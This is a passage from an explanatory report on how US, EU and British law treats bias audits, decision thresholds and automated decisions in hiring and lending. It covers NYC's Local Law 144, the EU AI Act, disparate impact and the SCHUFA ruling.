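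The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department.

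The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more published audits and reduce the selection problem, but the audits would still measure the same things. The Comptroller tested whether employers and the city had followed the law, not whether the tools discriminated. So far, neither the small number of audits nor their mostly acceptable ratios can show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

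### Rules in Europe, Colorado and Illinois

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) takes a broader approach. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to meet requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight:

- On data, the European Commission's *Article 10* describes duties to look for possible biases, take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them, and use data that is sufficiently representative of the people concerned.
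- On accuracy, Article 15 requires an appropriate level for the system's purpose and requires the developer to state that level in the instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must also limit feedback loops that could make its outputs more biased.
- On oversight, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

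None of these articles gives a number, so a developer has to decide what accuracy is "appropriate" and whether one group's error rate is acceptable. Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, cites this delay as one of its reasons. For the uses listed above, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

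The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Union amendment, also limits how the rules apply to older systems. A lending agent that a bank introduces before the start date will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities do not get this lasting exemption.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, which can prevent an organisation from comparing groups. A new Article 4a helps auditors by allowing organisations that develop or use AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

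The conditions may make some audits difficult. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to prevent a bank from giving it to an outside auditor. The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it might have to collect the data again to repeat the audit a year later. Article 4a permits but does not require this kind of testing by organisations that only use a high-risk system.

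In the United States, DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 and dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination by AI. The new law covers automated tools used in important decisions about people, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. If a tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. A lending agent's recommendation could materially influence a loan officer, so deferring a case to the officer might not take it outside the law.

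Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Cunningham and Witt report that, since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it.

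Most of these rules apply only to specified kinds of decisions. Alexander and colleagues, who found bias in agents' everyday choices, point out that both Local Law 144 and the EU's Act focus on areas such as employment and education. An agent that books travel or buys groceries for people of different backgrounds may therefore not require an audit.

### US federal policy since April 2025

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In employment, if an applicant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused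 to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

Impact ratios are mainly evidence of disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, decided to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

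An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and applicants can still sue without the government's help. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring a collective claim about screening software made by Workday. Employers still have a legal reason to audit, although a low impact ratio is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation.

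### Why separate cut-offs are unlawful in hiring

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids an employer that finds a disparate impact from lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-off scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, in which government employment offices reported applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Two people with the same number of correct answers could therefore receive different scores.

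The ban appears to rule out the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, at least for hiring tests and these traits, even if those cut-offs would make error rates more equal. Recalibrating scores separately by race is also risky. It may make the scores more accurate, but it still adjusts them by race, and the statute has no exception for accuracy.

An employer takes less legal risk by recalibrating the tool without regard to group membership, for example by lowering its confidence for everyone with a short work history. The employer still needs evidence that a short work history explains the tool's errors, because a court could treat using a feature merely to stand in for race as disguised disparate treatment.

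An employer can also move the cut-off for everyone. In the example above, the impact ratio was 0.64 when the employer interviewed the top tenth of applicants. Interviewing the top half would raise the ratio to 0.82 but require five times as many interviews. Better inputs or a better prediction target may reduce the disparity with less extra work, as they did for the American health score.

After *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer is on firmer legal ground if it audits and corrects a tool before using it on real applicants. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court did not forbid employers to consider fairness while designing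 a test.

The 1991 ban concerns scores and results, so it does not clearly cover an action threshold that only determines who reviews an application. But sending Black applicants to a recruiter at 94% confidence while letting the system decide about white applicants at the same confidence would treat the two groups differently because of race. Black applicants could claim disparate treatment under the general law if the difference delayed their applications or reduced their chances. A single action threshold avoids that problem, though it may produce unequal coverage.

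The 1991 ban does not apply to loans, but federal credit rules similarly forbid lenders to use race or sex when they assess creditworthiness. Lenders also may not ask for an applicant's race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. A bank in the United States may therefore be barred from setting a separate threshold for group B and also lack the data to find out whether it needs one.

### A neutral threshold under British law

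Sargeant and colleagues argue that applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone can be unlawful under Britain's Equality Act 2010 if it sends more people from a protected group to a separate review. The Act distinguishes direct discrimination, which is similar to disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact.

They consider direct discrimination unlikely. British courts usually require a very close link between the rule and the protected trait, such as the link between pregnancy and sex. A model's uncertainty is only loosely connected to group membership, because it depends on many things, including the quality of the data and how well the model fits it.

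In an indirect discrimination claim, a court would ask three questions. The first is whether the organisation applies a "provision, criterion or practice", and a rule that withholds every prediction below a set confidence would count as one. The second is whether the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. In the lending example with a 90% threshold, 50% of group B waited for an officer, compared with 40% of group A. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a longer wait and a less consistent decision process can be a disadvantage even if the applicant eventually gets the loan.

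The third question is whether the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions is a legitimate aim, but the bank would have to show that its threshold does this, with evidence that officers get more of the deferred cases right than the agent would.

The bank would also have to consider less discriminatory alternatives. Its position would be weaker if group B's low confidence came from a calibration error that the bank could have corrected. Sargeant and colleagues list recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and warnings as alternatives. Separate thresholds look doubtful, because a rule that openly depends on race could be direct discrimination, which the Act does not generally allow an organisation to justify.

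They prefer a warning to withholding the prediction because a warning keeps the process the same for everyone and leaves the officer with information that may be useful. This makes it easier to defend as proportionate. But a bank that used warnings could still lose if its records showed that officers responded by refusing creditworthy applicants from one group more often. It would then have to consider clearer explanations, more training, or requiring officers to record their reasons.

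This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. Sargeant and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their analysis is the first of its kind in British law. A court might decide that human review benefits applicants, or that a short delay is too minor to count. Still, the argument gives lenders a reason to measure coverage and waiting times, as well as errors, for each group.

British public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In a 2020 case brought by Edward Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should ask suppliers about calibration within groups before buying a system, and keep monitoring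 the system afterwards. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

### When a score counts as a decision

An action threshold divides cases between a machine and a person, but European law does not always allow that division. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. It must also provide safeguards, which in the case of a contract or consent include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

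The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. She asked for information about the score, but SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighed the factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

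The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the result. The rule would not have applied to the agency because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not have explained the score because it didn't know how it was calculated.

The same reasoning could affect a lending agent that defers uncertain cases to loan officers. If officers almost always follow the agent's recommendation, a court may find that the agent made the decisions in those cases too. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA was a separate company and the agent belongs to the bank. But the bank would be unwise to rely on an officer's signature alone. It should record how often officers disagree with the agent, and whether they have the time, information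 and authority to do so.

Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. Sargeant and colleagues explain that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make solely automated decisions by default unless they use especially sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase whose scope is still unclear. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends.

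The rules on automated decisions and the Equality Act can favour different designs. An officer who never sees the agent's recommendation is clearly making the decision, so withholding it is safer under the rules on automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues consider withholding it riskier under the Equality Act, because it puts some groups through a different process more often than others. A bank that shows the recommendation with a warning would need records of genuine disagreement by officers to satisfy the rules on automated decisions, and a comparison of those disagreements by group to satisfy the Equality Act.
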